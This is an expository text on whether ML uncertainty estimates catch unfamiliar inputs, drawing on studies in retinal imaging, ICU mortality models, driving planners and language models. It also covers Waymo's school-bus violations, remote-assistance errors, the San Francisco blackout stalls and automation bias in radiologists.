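Training ten networks is impractical for the largest models, so several methods from 2026 are designed to produce credal sets with less computation. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one trained network. The method calculates how far the network's probabilities could move before it no longer plausibly explained the training data.

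For each class $k$, the program adds a constant $t$ to that class's logit for every training image. The further $t$ is from zero, the less probable the training labels become under the altered network. The developer sets a limit, for instance that the labels must stay at least half as probable as before, and the program finds the lowest and highest values of $t$ that meet it. Adding each value to the class's logit for a new image gives the lower and upper probabilities of that class. The method requires no retraining, so it also works with large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text.

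The saving has a price, which follows from the formula. If the network gives class $k$ a probability of $p$, shifting its logit by $t$ changes this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{t}}$$

The permitted range of $t$ comes from the training data and is the same for every new image, so the interval depends only on $p$. If $t$ can range from −0.5 to 0.5, a nevus probability of 0.97 becomes an interval from 0.95 to 0.98, whether the image shows an ordinary mole or a cancer missing from the list. The interval reflects how precisely the training data determine the network's general tendency to predict nevus, but it adds no information about whether this image is familiar.

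The decalibration paper reports competitive results in detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the later *probly* comparison, whose authors include the same five researchers, the method did worse than an ordinary single network. Its AUC was 0.68 versus the network's 0.78 for very different images on ImageNet, and 0.60 versus 0.91 on CIFAR-10. The intervals may still be useful for familiar inputs.

Semantic entropy, which *probly* also includes, measures a chatbot's uncertainty about its advice rather than its wording. The program generates several answers to one question, uses a second language model to group them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all recommend emergency care in different words, the entropy is 0. If six recommend emergency care and four recommend waiting, it is 0.67. But all the answers come from one model with fixed weights, so a mistake the model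 makes every time also produces an entropy of 0.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compare several versions of a language model instead. To save computation, they leave the large model unchanged and train five adapters, small sets of additional weights, each with different settings and a different sample of the training data. Each possible answer then has a lower and an upper probability across the five versions. The program gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that remain possible. In the earlier example with five melanoma predictions, the intervals of 0.02 to 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.98 overlap, so this rule would return both melanoma and nevus.

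On multiple-choice questions, the program gave a single answer in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. When the researchers corrupted the text that accompanied the questions, the program still gave a single answer in 65% to 71% of cases, down from 87% to 92%. The adapters all build on the same unchanged model, so they can share its mistakes.

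## Whether uncertainty estimates catch unfamiliar inputs in tests

An uncertainty estimate works as a safeguard only if it is high for inputs the model gets wrong. Researchers check this mainly by measuring whether the estimate separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, or whether accuracy improves when a specialist handles the cases the model is least certain about. The results depend heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. Several methods that did well on ordinary test data failed on data from a different country, and in one test on hospital records, most models were more certain about corrupted data than real data.

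### Detection scores and referral curves

To test detection, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and record the model's uncertainty about each. They usually summarise the results with an AUC (often written AUROC), which here measures how well the uncertainty scores separate the two groups. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to be more certain about the unfamiliar inputs.

The AUC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of flags that are false alarms does. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients has a disease missing from the training data. A detector with an AUC of about 0.96 might flag 80% of these patients and 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, it would flag 80 of the 100 with the disease and about 5,000 others, so only about 1 flag in 63 would be for an unfamiliar disease. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the model's predictions are right.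 Missing an unfamiliar input does no harm if the model labels it correctly, and the AUC doesn't count dangerous errors on familiar inputs.

A referral curve shows how well uncertainty estimates identify a model's errors. Researchers set aside the least certain share of the test cases, as if referring them to a specialist, and measure the model's accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for different shares. Accuracy rises as the share grows if wrong predictions tend to have higher uncertainty, and stays about level if the estimate is no better than random.

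Accuracy counts all errors alike, so the curve can rise while the most harmful errors remain. The test also ranks all the patients before referring any. But a clinic has to choose a threshold in advance and apply it to one patient at a time. After a change of camera, the same threshold might lead the clinic to refer far more or far fewer patients.

Neither test measures the effects of a delay, what the specialist does with the case, or what would have happened to the patient otherwise. A score that ranks cases well can help prevent harm, but the ranking alone does not show how much harm it prevents.

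### Referring uncertain eye photographs

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, ran a large early referral test in medicine. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy from 35,126 photographs of the retina, then used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the uncertainty of predictions for 53,576 other photographs. About 87% of the predictions were correct, rising to at least 90% when the most uncertain 20% were set aside.

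For 1,000 patients, these figures mean about 130 errors without referral. If 200 patients are referred, about 80 errors remain among the other 800, so the specialist receives about 50 of the 130. That is roughly twice the 26 expected if the 200 were chosen at random, but still fewer than half of the errors.

The improvement carried over to Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs not used in training. With 30% of cases referred, the AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease rose from 0.955 to 0.978 on Messidor and from 0.927 to 0.956 on the original test set. This AUC measures how well the network separates diseased eyes from the others, not how well it detects unfamiliar photographs. When Leibig and colleagues used the ordinary confidence score to choose the referrals, it did not consistently improve results. They also found that how sensitive their uncertainty estimate was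 to unfamiliar images depended on the task.

Other medical researchers adopted the method. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a systematic review, describes a similar test on eight types of skin lesion. It also describes a study in which repeated predictions on another kind of retinal scan varied more for false positives than for true positives.

### From the United States to India

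Messidor was a fairly easy test of unfamiliar data. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) used a harder one in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States, then tested them on 42,670 others from the same collection and on 2,929 from India, where the patients and equipment were different and the images noisier. The networks had to detect moderate or worse retinopathy, the level at which international guidelines recommend referral to an eye specialist.

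The table shows four of the twelve methods compared. Each cell gives the accuracy on the patients who were not referred, followed by the AUC for separating diseased eyes from the others. The mean-field networks in the last row use a Bayesian method that learns an average and a spread for every weight.

| | US, none referred | US, 50% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
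|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deterministic network | 88.6% / 0.874 | 95.9% / 0.911 | 86.2% / 0.922 | 87.6% / 0.801 | 85.4% / 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% / 0.914 | 97.4% / 0.953 | 86.8% / 0.940 | 88.1% / 0.874 | 88.2% / 0.653 |
| Ensemble of three ordinary networks | 90.3% / 0.903 | 97.2% / 0.917 | 87.5% / 0.942 | 92.4% / 0.912 | 90.1% / 0.674 |
| Ensemble of three mean-field networks | 87.8% / 0.854 | 95.4% / 0.863 | 87.0% / 0.932 | 93.7% / 0.949 | 94.0% / 0.942 |

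On the US photographs, referral improved every method's results. Even the single deterministic network, which can use only its ordinary confidence score, came within two percentage points of the best accuracy in the table. The confidence score did better here than Leibig and colleagues reported, so its value for familiar images seems to depend on the network.

On the Indian photographs, referring uncertain cases to specialists hardly helped the single network. Without referral, it would mislabel 138 of 1,000 patients. If the clinic referred the 700 patients with the least certain predictions, the network would mislabel about 44 of the other 300, slightly more than the 41 expected if the clinic had picked the 700 at random.

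A clinic that used the US results to choose a referral rate could also see more errors than it expected. When half the patients were referred, Monte Carlo dropout mislabelled 2.6% of the rest in the US test and 11.9% in India.

For most methods, the AUC on the remaining Indian patients fell as the referral rate rose, even where accuracy stayed high. The single network had an accuracy of 85.4% but an AUC of only 0.554, close to guessing. This can happen if most of the remaining patients belong to one class and the model confidently gives nearly every patient that label. If the few others have the disease, the model misses the patients it was meant to find despite its high accuracy.

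This did not show up in the usual test score, AUC. Before any referral, every method had a higher AUC in India than in the US, and Band and colleagues found that the different proportions of diseased eyes did not explain the gap. A developer who looked only at AUC could conclude that both the model and its uncertainty estimates worked well in India.

In another test, Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs with at most moderate retinopathy, then tested them on 3,524 photographs of the two most advanced stages. Accuracy rose steadily with the referral rate. Monte Carlo dropout labelled all the remaining photographs correctly once it had referred about half, while the single network needed a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher to do the same.

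Patients with advanced disease should all see a specialist, so an uncertain prediction, which sends them to one, leads to the right outcome. A confident prediction of "healthy" would harm them. The single network and the mean-field networks both had low uncertainty for many of their wrong predictions, so a specialist would not have seen those cases. Mean-field networks were among the best methods for the Indian photographs but among the worst for advanced disease. Monte Carlo dropout did well on advanced disease but badly in India. A hospital that does not know which change it will face has no clear basis for choosing between the two methods.

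### Intensive care records with impossible values

Many medical models use tables of numbers instead of images. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran detection tests on models that predicted whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital, using 588 numbers that summarised measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure over the first 48 hours. The patient records came from MIMIC-III, which covered 21,139 stays at a hospital in Boston, and eICU, which covered 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. Most of the models predicted deaths about equally well, with an AUC of around 0.84 or 0.85.

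To imitate faulty data, Ulmer and colleagues picked one of the 588 numbers at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. They repeated this with 100 different numbers for each model. For most of the models, detection got worse as the values became more extreme, even though larger errors should be easier to detect. The AUC fell far below 0.5, which means the models were more certain about corrupted records than about genuine ones.

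Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had this problem too. Two exceptions were the anchored ensemble, which keeps its members different by tying each to its own random starting point during training, and a Bayesian network that was poor at its main task of predicting deaths (AUC about 0.62). Two programs that modelled the records themselves, without predicting deaths, also detected the corruption.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) offers a mathematical explanation. Hein and colleagues had proved that a ReLU network usually becomes fully confident as the whole input grows. *Know Your Limits* shows what happens when only one feature grows, and extends the argument to methods that combine several networks.

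Suppose that feature $x_d$ grows by a factor $\alpha$ while the other features stay the same. As in the earlier proof, the input eventually reaches a last region for each network $k$, where the difference between the logits of classes $c$ and $c'$ is

$$\bigl(v^{(k)}_{cd} - v^{(k)}_{c'd}\bigr)\,\alpha x_d + \text{constant}$$

where $v^{(k)}_{cd}$ is the weight that connects the feature to the logit of class $c$. If the two weights differ, the gap grows without limit and softmax moves all the probability from one class to the other. If they are equal, the ratio of the two probabilities stays fixed. Either way, the probabilities of each network approach fixed values. The average, variance, entropy and mutual information of several networks depend only on those probabilities, so they approach fixed values as well. Beyond some distance, making the input stranger no longer makes the model less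 certain.

The formal theorem assumes that, in the last region, every logit responds to every feature. Ulmer and Cinà expect exceptions to be rare. In one of their examples with artificial data, about 6% of the plotted points violated the assumption.

For a single network with no two equal weights for the feature, the limit is full confidence in one class. For an ensemble, the theorem shows that the uncertainty stops changing, but not that it ends up low. Suppose five networks predict the risk of death, and a typing error makes a patient's heart rate 100 times too high. If all five have learned that a fast heart rate is dangerous, they may all return a probability close to 1. Their disagreement and the entropy of their average are then close to zero. If three networks return 1 and two return 0, the average is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67, which is nearly the maximum and would be a clear warning.

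An ensemble's members learn from the same patients, so they are likely to make similar predictions from a measurement strongly linked to death. This would explain the results with corrupted records, and why the anchored ensemble, whose members vary more, did better. It also suggests that adding members trained the same way may not help much with this kind of error.

The theorem does not cover features with a few fixed values, such as a diagnosis code, and Ulmer and Cinà did not establish whether it holds for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that is common in language models. It also applies only to inputs far from the training data, such as a heart rate of 8,000, which a simple check could reject. It does not explain errors on patients whose measurements are all plausible.

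### New groups of patients

Ulmer and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates on whole groups of patients they had left out of the training data, such as newborns, emergency admissions or patients with a particular diagnosis. Ovadia and colleagues had found that some methods held up fairly well under artificial distortions. Ulmer and colleagues argue that this does not guarantee good results in a hospital, where a new group of patients differs in many measurements at once.

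In the Boston records, the models recognised only the newborns as unfamiliar. Newborns differed from the training patients in more measurements than any other group did, and a hospital could identify them by their date of birth. None of the models reliably recognised the other groups, including the two that had detected the corrupted values. Results for the other groups were similar in the national records, which had too few suitable newborns to test.

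Some of these misses may have been harmless. If a model predicts deaths as well for a group it never trained on as for other patients, there is little reason to flag that group. For emergency admissions, though, the predictions got worse without a matching rise in uncertainty. The models' AUC for predicting deaths in this group was only 0.71 to 0.74, and they were barely better than chance at recognising these patients as unfamiliar. Ulmer and colleagues point out that staff might treat several such patients before anyone noticed.

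Their last test used one set of records for training and the other as the unfamiliar data. The two sets hardly overlapped when plotted together. The anchored ensemble and the weak Bayesian network flagged the national records as unfamiliar after training on the Boston ones, but not the other way round. Predictions of death still transferred well between the two sets, so the detection test was stricter here than the medical task required.

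These were small networks from 2020, and larger ones might do better, but the gap between unusual records and unusual patients has a more general cause. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the missed groups are scattered among the training patients even when many of their individual measurements differ, and that a model relies on some features more than others. An uncertainty estimate based on the model's predictions can miss a difference in a feature the model hardly uses.

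### Planners in unfamiliar road layouts

In driving, the estimate has to arrive before the car does. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested planners that learn to drive by imitating recorded trips. Given a scene $x$, each network $k$ in an ensemble calculates how likely an expert would be to drive a proposed path $y$. The measure of uncertainty is how much the networks disagree:

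$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\bigl[\log q_k(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The researchers trained the planners in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, none of which appear in that town. The table shows how often each planner reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
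| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, trusts the most favourable network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, averages the networks | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, trusts the least favourable network | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The single-network planner had earlier solved an established CARLA test almost perfectly when it moved from this town to a second one. That test did not reveal the weakness that appeared at the roundabouts.

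The ensemble helped only when the planner had a suitable rule for using it. Out of 50 attempts at roundabouts, the planner that relied on the most favourable network succeeded in 3, fewer than the single network's 10. The planner that relied on the least favourable network, the maximin rule described earlier, succeeded in 21, a large improvement but still less than half. Knowing that the networks disagree does not give the car a good path if none of them has learned to drive around a roundabout.

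Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method they compared and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning sign, but the probability that the single network assigned to the chosen path was not. Four seconds would often be enough to slow down or stop. How useful the warning would be on a road also depends on how often the networks disagree just as strongly on trips that end safely.

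### Warnings before a car leaves the road

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) also measured false alarms. They trained a network on images from a sunny track in the Udacity simulator to steer a car at 30 mph. They then tested it in snow, fog, rain and darkness, and tested deliberately faulty versions of the network in sunshine. Their tests included 265 failures in which the car left the track.

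They used sunny drives to set an alarm threshold, then checked whether the uncertainty exceeded it in the last three seconds before each failure. In the table, the first figure is the share of failures with a warning and the second is the share of warnings that were correct. Both figures are averages over warnings given one, two and three seconds ahead.

| | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks |
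|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% / 42% | 92% / 96% | 95% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |

SelfOracle, an earlier method, monitors the camera images instead of the steering network's uncertainty. It trains a second network to reconstruct ordinary images and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. It had trouble with the faulty networks because the sunny images looked normal and the fault was in the steering.

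Ensembles did best overall, and according to the paper's summary they detected most failures "without any false alarms". In extreme weather, that was true only of the ensemble of 50 networks. With 5 or 10 networks, which Grewal and colleagues consider more practical, 58% of the warnings in extreme weather were false, and SelfOracle had far fewer false alarms. The ensembles also missed more failures in moderate weather than in extreme weather. In moderate weather, they gave no warning three seconds ahead for 21% to 30% of failures. A mild change can make the car leave the road without making the networks disagree in time.

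The share of correct warnings would be much lower on a real road, because failures would be much rarer. Suppose a good detector raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 three-second periods. An hour contains 1,200 such periods, so it raises about 1.2 false alarms an hour. If the car would otherwise leave the road once in 1,000 hours, the detector produces about 1,200 false alarms for every real failure. A test with 265 failures in a few dozen laps can't reveal this problem.

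Computing time was not an obstacle in the simulator. On an ordinary desktop processor, the ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. But the networks were small, at about 4.7 megabytes each. A car that has to recognise pedestrians, signs and other vehicles needs much larger networks, and running 50 copies of those would take much more computing time.

Simulators also leave out much of what makes driving dangerous. A simulated scene contains only what a programmer thought to include, so somebody anticipated even the "unfamiliar" scenes. Grewal and colleagues tested only whether a car could stay on the track. Filos and colleagues assumed the car always knew its exact position, and the scenes in the table above were difficult because of the shape of the road. In Tempe, the difficulty was a person crossing where the software made no allowance for anyone to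 cross.

Filos and colleagues used real recordings in another test, in which their ensembles predicted the path of a car in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the cautious version's average error was about 10% lower than the single network's. But the researchers could not control how the recordings were divided between training and testing, so this is evidence about new trips and not necessarily about unfamiliar conditions. The predictions were also not used to drive the car.

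### Which of these findings hold up in newer tests

The 2026 comparison by Hofman and colleagues confirms that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones than when they are very different. Their ensemble had an AUC of 0.783 for unfamiliar photographs similar to those in ImageNet. If someone picked one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph at random, the ensemble would be more uncertain about the familiar one in about 22 of 100 cases.

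Ensembles also still do better, but by less than one might expect from the driving tests. For very different photographs, the ensemble's AUC was only about 0.04 higher than a single ordinary network's on ImageNet, and about 0.02 higher on CIFAR-10.

The newer results on pretraining, described earlier, concern calibration, so they do not show that a pretrained model would recognise an unfamiliar input.

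Language models' uncertainty estimates have similar gaps. In the tests described earlier, chatbots were highly confident about every psychiatric emergency they underestimated, and the credal language models still gave a single answer to most questions after researchers corrupted the accompanying text.

### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

The estimates work best when an input differs from the training data in many ways that matter to the model. Examples include newborns for a model trained on adult patients, snow at night for a network trained in sunshine, and pictures of clothing for a model trained on handwritten digits. A person or a simple program could also easily recognise many of these inputs as unfamiliar.

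Uncertainty estimates work much less well when most of the input looks normal. An emergency patient may have a blood pressure and heart rate that also occur among planned admissions, but those measurements may relate differently to the risk of death. As with the ink markings on skin lesions, a network that has learned the wrong link applies it with its usual confidence, and other networks trained on the same data will often make the same prediction. More extreme values do not necessarily make an unfamiliar input easier to catch, as the corrupted hospital records show.

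A single AUC can hide this difference. Suppose that 90% of the unfamiliar inputs in a benchmark are very different from the training data and a detector has an AUC of 0.99 for them. The other 10% are similar to the training data, and the AUC for them is 0.60. The overall figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.951$$

which looks excellent. If the very different inputs are blank images and photographs of furniture, and the similar ones are rare cancers, nearly all of the score comes from cases that would never have harmed a patient. A developer who wants to know whether the estimate protects patients has to measure it separately for the rare cancers, and count how many of the missed ones the model labelled as harmless.

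High uncertainty is therefore a good reason to look at a case again, but low uncertainty is much weaker evidence that a prediction is right, especially if nobody has tested the model on that hospital, camera or patient group.

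## What people and machines do when a model signals doubt

A model's warning prevents harm only if a person or another program then responds correctly and in time. When a car stops and requests help, or software sends a scan to a radiologist, a second process begins, and it makes errors of its own. Suppose a model flags 80% of its dangerous errors, the people who receive the flagged cases get 90% of them right, and 95% of their answers arrive in time. The share of dangerous errors prevented is

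$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.68$$

Almost a third of failures still get through. A better uncertainty estimate raises only the share of failures detected, which is also all that detection tests measure. In Tempe, the person meant to respond was a test operator who was looking away from the road. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo taxi detected its own uncertainty, stopped and requested help from a person, but still did the wrong thing.

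### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta, Georgia, approached a school bus with its stop signals on from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

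Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It told NHTSA that the defect came from a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. A feature of the software keeps Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Afterwards, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car to make room.

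The software made this error when it predicted what the school bus would do next, so more certainty that the object was a school bus would not have prevented it. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said no collisions had resulted.

Other incidents may have had other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in Atlanta "since May". If any of them happened before 20 August, the new release can't have caused it. In Austin, the school district had documented 19 cases by late November. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove past, according to the district's letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its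 self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that five of the Austin cases occurred in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have been updated yet. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do.

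The district had counted 23 violations by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation. Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued after the recall. The best-documented of these later cases involves a different kind of mistake.

### A question and a wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was a clear, dry morning. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

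1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. No other vehicle had stopped before it.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise its cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
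6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. A human driver behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. The car's first response and its question were both right. If it had stayed where it was until the bus pulled in its stop arms, the answer would not have mattered.

The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misread the picture, received a poor or late one, or pressed the wrong button. The agent was in the United States, so the answer can't be explained by one suspicion about Waymo's remote staff, that those who work overseas don't know American traffic rules.

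The car also had evidence of its own, and an invented example shows how it could have used it. Suppose its software put the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents give the wrong answer to this question 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

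That risk is much too high when the alternative is to wait another half minute. If the company tolerated a risk of 1%, a single "No" would be enough only when the car's own estimate was below about 33%. Above that, the car could ask a second agent. Two "No" answers would bring the 90% down to about 0.4% if they were independent, but answers from two people looking at the same bad picture are not really independent.

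Waymo has said that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, but it is not known why the software didn't do so here. It may have treated the agent's answer as final, or its own estimate may have been low. In the first case, the software discarded useful information as soon as a person replied. Similar information is lost when a planner receives only the top label.

Regulators had asked about the role of remote staff before this incident. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) under what criteria its software or a remote agent could decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

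### Whether the recall worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the new software. It will also investigate what caused these later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026.

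NHTSA's statement shows that the update did not end the problem, but it does not establish that the cars got worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year and included more school days, so the total number of incidents could have been higher even if the weekly rate fell. The update may even have removed the original fault, if the later incidents had another cause, such as wrong answers from agents.

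Waymo's reply is also hard to weigh, because a citation requires a record of the violation. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas Atlanta depended on witnesses. By his rough calculation, Waymo's cars broke school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The company claimed the opposite. A proper comparison requires the number of stopped school buses that each group encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for its own cars, but the comparison also requires the number for human drivers.

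### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo's agents normally answer questions and make suggestions while the car's software drives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43 cars. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines.

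The companies do not make public how often their cars ask for help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them in early 2026, and all refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his staff. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the report's figures come from the companies. Without the number of requests, nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether its agents make a mistake like the one in Austin once in a hundred requests, which would be alarming, or once in ten million.

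Waymo's connection delay averages 150 milliseconds one way for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas. At 40 mph, a car travels about 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. This would matter a great deal if the agent were steering, and the report cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. When the agent only gives advice, the time they take to respond is usually much longer than the network delay. If an agent needs ten seconds to look at the scene and reply, a car still moving at 40 mph will have travelled about 180 metres. Remote assistance can therefore help a car that has already stopped safely, but it could not have helped in the last 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash.

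### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first sent a request for an agent to confirm that it could go. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars wait until an agent deals with such a request, and that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

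In the early hours this worked. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. As the power cut went on into the evening, requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them, and cars stood in the road while they waited. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more in Waymo's data. (That is the number of stops and not of cars, since one car could stop many times.)

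San Francisco told the commission that the stopped cars had directly affected the fire department's response in three events. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and at least once emergency staff waited 53 minutes for someone to pick up, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the same surge of requests had slowed the hotline. Waymo apologised and agreed with the city that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

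A queue like this can form suddenly because the cars run the same software, so a power cut makes them all request help at about the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 agents are free and each needs 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 100 a minute. Each car drives for one minute, reaches another junction where the lights are out, and requests help. With 100 cars, the agents keep up and each car waits half a minute. With 500 cars, the agents can answer each car only once every five minutes, so it drives for one minute and waits for four. With 1,000 cars, it waits for nine. In reality, the cars also block each other, which makes the delays longer.

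Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the standstill looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is fair to the extent that more agents, or an earlier decision to take the cars off the road, would have prevented much of it. But the rule that made cars send a request and wait was also part of the design. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution when it had few cars, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, attributed the trouble to the scale of the blackout combined with the system's "cautious approach" to dark junctions.

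In response, Waymo began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This reduces needless requests, but some of the requests may have been warranted. For example, information about a power cut does not help a car that sends a request because it cannot predict whether a cyclist is about to cross.

### When stopping is a safe fallback

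Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set minimum requirements for this condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver wouldn't, should arguably not count as fully able to drive itself.

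Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is and what is approaching it. In Austin, the Waymo car had stopped where the law required, and waiting made the situation safer because the children were getting on the bus. On a flooded road, stopping works if the car stops before reaching the water. On a motorway, a car stopped in a lane may be a serious hazard, so pulling onto the shoulder is better if the software can still find it. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars pull over when they lose contact with the companies' agents. This assumes that whatever the software failed to interpret does not also prevent the car from pulling over.

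Whether a car should ask for help also depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose that crossing a dark junction without help has an expected harm of 2 units, that an agent's answer would remove this risk entirely, and that a car blocking the junction causes everyone else 1 unit of harm per minute. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer comes within two minutes, because a longer wait does more harm than the answer could prevent. A car that waits indefinitely could exceed that limit. A car with a time limit could instead pull over or cross slowly, as at a four-way stop, once the time ran out, but it would need to choose between these options before entering the junction.

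A stopped car also has to get moving again. Smith noticed that some of the stalled cars in San Francisco were blocking others, so an agent who answered requests in the order they arrived might release a car that was still blocked. He suggests that companies may have to treat the fleet as one system and free particular cars first.

### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

A doctor who receives a doubtful case usually has more time than a remote agent and can examine the patient. But doctors, too, may accept the software's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

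Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists saw 40 more images, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion. The table gives the share of images they rated correctly.

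| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. That group had only five radiologists, so its figure is imprecise. The test was also harsher than ordinary practice, because a product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust.

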